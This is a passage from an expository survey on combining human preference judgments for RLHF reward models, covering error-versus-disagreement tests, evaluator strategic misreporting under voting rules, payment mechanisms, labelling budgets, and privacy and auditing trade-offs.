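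*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests deciding where each task falls on a spectrum from noise to meaningful disagreement. A developer can use several tests to do this:

- Ask the same people again a few days later, with different wording and in a different order. If their answers change, they may not have a stable preference.
- Look for contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and separates them from subjective disagreement.
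- Ask for reasons, or let evaluators discuss the case. Agreement after someone points out a missed fact suggests error.
- Compare each person's answers across prompts. Independent mistakes should not put the same people on the same side every time, but differences in values often will.

The last test can mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one evaluator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Their disagreement would look like a stable difference in values, but clearer instructions might be a better remedy than separate reward models.

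These tests are too expensive to run on every prompt, so a developer could use automated tools to choose which prompts to test. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the full spread of evaluators' scores and used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a chatbot benchmark. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the prompt was unclear. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its model's predicted rewards more often had several peaks when human ratings were more polarised.

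Ordinary language models may also help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average agreement between 13 models and a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the other humans. However, an AI judge's confidence is not a reliable guide. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed.

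None of these tools can determine why people disagree, so the developer still has to collect repeated labels or reasons for the prompts the tools flag. It also makes sense to store every individual label, since the developer can compute a majority later but can't recover the individual labels from it.

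## Strategic feedback and the cost of labels

The tests for error and differing values assume that evaluators answer honestly. But an evaluator who cares how the finished model behaves can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they consider right. The median is 6 in both cases, so lying wouldn't help the evaluator if the ratings were combined by median.

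The median is safe only if the evaluator's sole aim is to move this one rating closer to their own. In RLHF, they may care more about which response wins:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 6 | 7 |
| Second evaluator | 4 | 2 |
| Third evaluator | 9 | 5 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

The first evaluator prefers B, but A has the higher median. If that evaluator reports 0 for A, A's median drops to 4 and B wins.

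The median also doesn't protect against people who vote more than once, a problem Conitzer and colleagues mention for internet voting. In the first example, an evaluator who opens two extra accounts turns 3, 6, 6 into 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, and the median falls from 6 to 3.

### False rankings

In the earlier 23-voter jury, C wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Nine evaluators rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them claim to rank A second and C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins. If all nine do so, A, their least favourite, wins with 29 points. An evaluator who wants to gain by misreporting therefore needs some idea of how the others will vote.

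Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training creates the same incentive, because it follows the Borda count under ideal conditions. The two evaluators would only have to choose A over C when comparing that pair.

Other voting rules don't remove the problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, every such rule either lets one voter decide alone or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. This applies to ranked pairs and instant runoff as well as the Borda count.

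A single majority vote between two responses gives evaluators no reason to vote falsely, because a false vote can only help the response they like less. But training on majority labels combines several votes, which can give them one. In the 23-voter jury, each response wins one pairing, so all three get the same reward. If an evaluator who ranks them ABC voted for B over A, A's 12–11 win would become an 11–12 loss, and B would beat both A and C. An evaluator who likes B nearly as much as A would prefer this to a three-way tie that includes C.

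We can't infer from the theorem how often evaluators would find such opportunities or use them. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to lie if they don't know the voting rule or other people's preferences, but they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. Publishing the rule and the ballots helps would-be manipulators as well as auditors, so keeping evaluators ignorant also conflicts with one of the attractions of the ranking stage.

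Paid contractors who will never use the model probably have little reason to steer it, but users and campaign groups may have more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats data collection as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that work even when participants act in their own interest.

### Exaggerated preferences

Evaluators can also gain by exaggerating the strength of their preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for pooled training when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose ten evaluators each judge the same pair of responses many times, and the language model then gives each response as often as they chose it. An evaluator with a reward gap of 1 between the two responses would normally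 pick their favourite 73% of the time. Picking it every time raises its share of the model's answers by 2.7 percentage points.

This incentive disappears if everyone already chooses with perfect consistency. The proof also assumes that the language model reproduces the vote shares. With three or more responses and a small β, the response with the highest reward gets most of the probability, and people can again benefit from ranking responses falsely.

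At the rating stage, predicting ratings from features dilutes one person's influence. Suppose the evaluator who reported 0 instead of 3 shares a profile with nine others who honestly report 3. The network would predict about 2.7 for that profile, and the average across the three profiles would fall from 5 to 4.9 rather than to 4. If all ten reported 0, the average would still fall to 4.

Population weights can reverse this protection. Suppose nurses are 10% of a chatbot's users but only 10 of its 1,000 evaluators. If each nurse contributes equally to the predictions for nurses, each controls about 1% of the average reward, ten times as much as under equal weighting. An evaluator could falsely claim to be a nurse to gain that influence. The developer has even more power, because they choose which features count and how much weight each profile gets.

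Rules that protect the worst-off are especially easy to exploit. With ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the minimum is 3, and the evaluator who gave the 3 can lower it to 0 alone. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that max-min RLHF is open to manipulation.

### Charging evaluators for their influence

Park and colleagues propose making evaluators pay for their effect on others. In their earlier method, where evaluators report probabilities, an evaluator can gain by exaggerating. One pooling rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each response and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one evaluator gives A 60% and B 40%, while everyone else gives A 20% and B 80%. A's pooled probability is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or a third. If the first evaluator instead reports 87% for A, the lowest figure for B falls from 40% to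 13%, and A's pooled probability rises to about 60%, which is what that evaluator wanted.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer chooses the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each evaluator then pays the amount by which including their report increases the other evaluators' total distance from the chosen result.

The ratings example shows how this works if we measure distance by the squared difference, which makes the average the best result:

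| First evaluator's report | Combined rating | Own squared distance | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The lie brings the result closer to the evaluator's view, but the charge is larger than the gain. In general, an evaluator's total loss is their own distance plus everyone else's, minus an amount they can't affect. The developer's rule minimises the sum of the reported distances, so an evaluator who reports honestly makes the rule minimise their own total loss. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is therefore the best strategy, whatever the others report.

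The scheme preserves strength of preference, but it charges dissenters the most. In this example, the honest evaluator who gave a 3 pays 2, while each evaluator who gave a 6 pays 0.5. The developer also has to convert rating points into money, and a rich evaluator may be willing to pay for influence.

Park and colleagues suggest that governments could impose the charge as a tax, or AI companies could build it into evaluators' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

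### What honesty costs without payments

A method is strategyproof if no evaluator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that averaging individual rewards is not strategyproof. In a version of their example, the first evaluator values only detail and the second only warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first evaluator claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their reported reward for A falls to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Measured by their true preferences, the first evaluator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

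A strategyproof method gives evaluators no incentive to misreport their preferences. With k evaluators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or 20% with five evaluators. The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. By that theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed evaluator, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed responses, which may both be worthless to everyone.

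Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by assuming that the language model can adjust its average amount of each feature independently. Their method estimates each evaluator's weight on every feature and takes the median for each feature. To allow for estimation error, it chooses the language model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The maximum gain from lying then shrinks as each evaluator makes more comparisons.

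The performance guarantee relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of evaluators grows, which may not happen in a lopsided population. In the college-aid example, the median user prefers omitting the grant information by 1, but the average reward is 1.2 higher when it is included.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead have the language model choose between two responses, with evaluators voting on each choice separately. They prove that this is strategyproof if more votes for a response never make it less likely to be chosen, because evaluators can't gain a second vote by exaggerating. One such rule picks an evaluator at random for each question and follows their choice. A single language model can reproduce the average effect of this rule, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each evaluator.

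The lottery can do badly when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. In the college-aid example, it would omit the grant information 80% of the time, which gives a lower average reward than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper bound. In their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, the loss was limited, and it was smaller where people agreed more.

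Both approaches resist exaggeration by reducing the influence of strong preferences. A developer who combines ratings to protect a minority with a lot at stake therefore loses much of that protection by making the method strategyproof without payments.

### Spending 30,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 judgments. They could have five people judge each of 6,000 comparisons, or have 300 people judge 100 comparisons each, with no pair judged twice.

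| | Juries of five | 300 people, no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Different comparisons | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Judgments of each comparison | 5 | 1 |
| Best suited to | Finding the majority on each pair | Learning each person's preferences |
| Main weakness | Covers fewer prompts | Can't show how people divide on a particular pair |

The juries would cover 1,000 prompts with four responses each. On factual questions, the extra votes remove many errors, as in the medicine example, but they are less useful for measuring closely divided opinion. If 60% of the population prefers A, a random jury of five picks A only 68% of the time. The learned aggregation described earlier might make the budget go somewhat further if evaluators gave graded answers.

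Overlapping judgments also help the developer identify careless or hostile evaluators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how often each annotator reports each label, given the true preference. However, it assumes that every comparison has a true preference, so an annotator who consistently holds a minority view could look unreliable.

For the 300 individual reward models, 100 comparisons per person may not be enough. Park and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no method can make the worst-case error shrink faster than the inverse square root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. Within the same budget, this means 75 people making 400 comparisons each. A group that makes up 2% of the population would then have only one or two members among the evaluators, instead of about six.

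Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate preferences for each person and tested them on choices left out of the fitting:

| Choices | Comparisons per person | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 5 | 87.8% |
| Food donations | 45 | 7 | 79.5% |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 15 | 74.5% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 20 | 60.1% |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the amount of data can't explain all of this. More detailed individual models often did worse. Adding a squared term for each feature improved the predictions for only one of 200 people in the trolley dataset. The table also doesn't compare individual models with a shared reward, which predicted real chatbot judgments just as well in Eldagla and colleagues' test.

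Resistance to lying would require far more data. One error term in the median method's guarantee is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of evaluators, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons per evaluator. With 300 evaluators, eight features and 100 comparisons each, this is about 85. Reducing it to 1 would take 720,000 comparisons per evaluator. The calculation ignores constants, and actual performance may be much better than the guarantee, but the guarantee is not useful with only 100 comparisons each.

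A developer who only wants to know how preferences vary across the population could instead ask 15,000 people for two comparisons each. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences, and therefore to apply any welfare function. These proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the population meets further conditions.

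The same judgments can also provide both the jury votes and the individual records. If each of 300 people serves on 100 juries of five, together they cover 6,000 comparisons. The developer gets five votes on each pair and 100 judgments from each person, but covers 24,000 fewer pairs than if each pair were judged only once.

### Storage, personal data and auditing

If individual reward models share most of a network, training and storing them needn't add much to their cost. Separate 8-billion-parameter models for 300 people would take up about 4.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the developer would have to train all 300.

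A more serious drawback of the rating stage is the personal data it requires. The developer needs to know which judgments came from the same person, and often that person's features too, whereas at the ranking stage they can discard the link between evaluators and their ballots after checking that nobody voted twice. Removing names from the rating-stage records may not make them anonymous. Five age bands, ten regions and 20 occupations give 1,000 possible profiles, so many of the 300 evaluators would probably have a unique profile.

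Protecting privacy makes it harder to prevent manipulation, because the developer might have to ask for proof of employment to stop people from falsely claiming to be nurses. Deleting someone's data is also harder once a shared network has learned from it, since deleting their personal weights doesn't remove their influence on the rest of the network.

After recounting a jury's votes, an auditor still has to check whether the reward model matches the result. Pooled training has no stated rule to check against, although Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that it already weights people differently through the selection of who enters the labelling pool.

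At the rating stage, the auditor can inspect the population weights and the welfare function directly. The predicted ratings are harder to check, because the auditor has to ask real people about new responses and compare their answers with the predictions, preferably group by group.

A developer could also promise each evaluator a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the chatbot data. Some people did worse than under random choice when the language model followed the average reward, pooled training or the strategyproof lottery. Setting a floor protected them but lowered average welfare, and meeting a few people's floors caused most of the drop. An auditor could check the promise against the estimated rewards, but evaluators would then have a reason to exaggerate how badly the model serves them.
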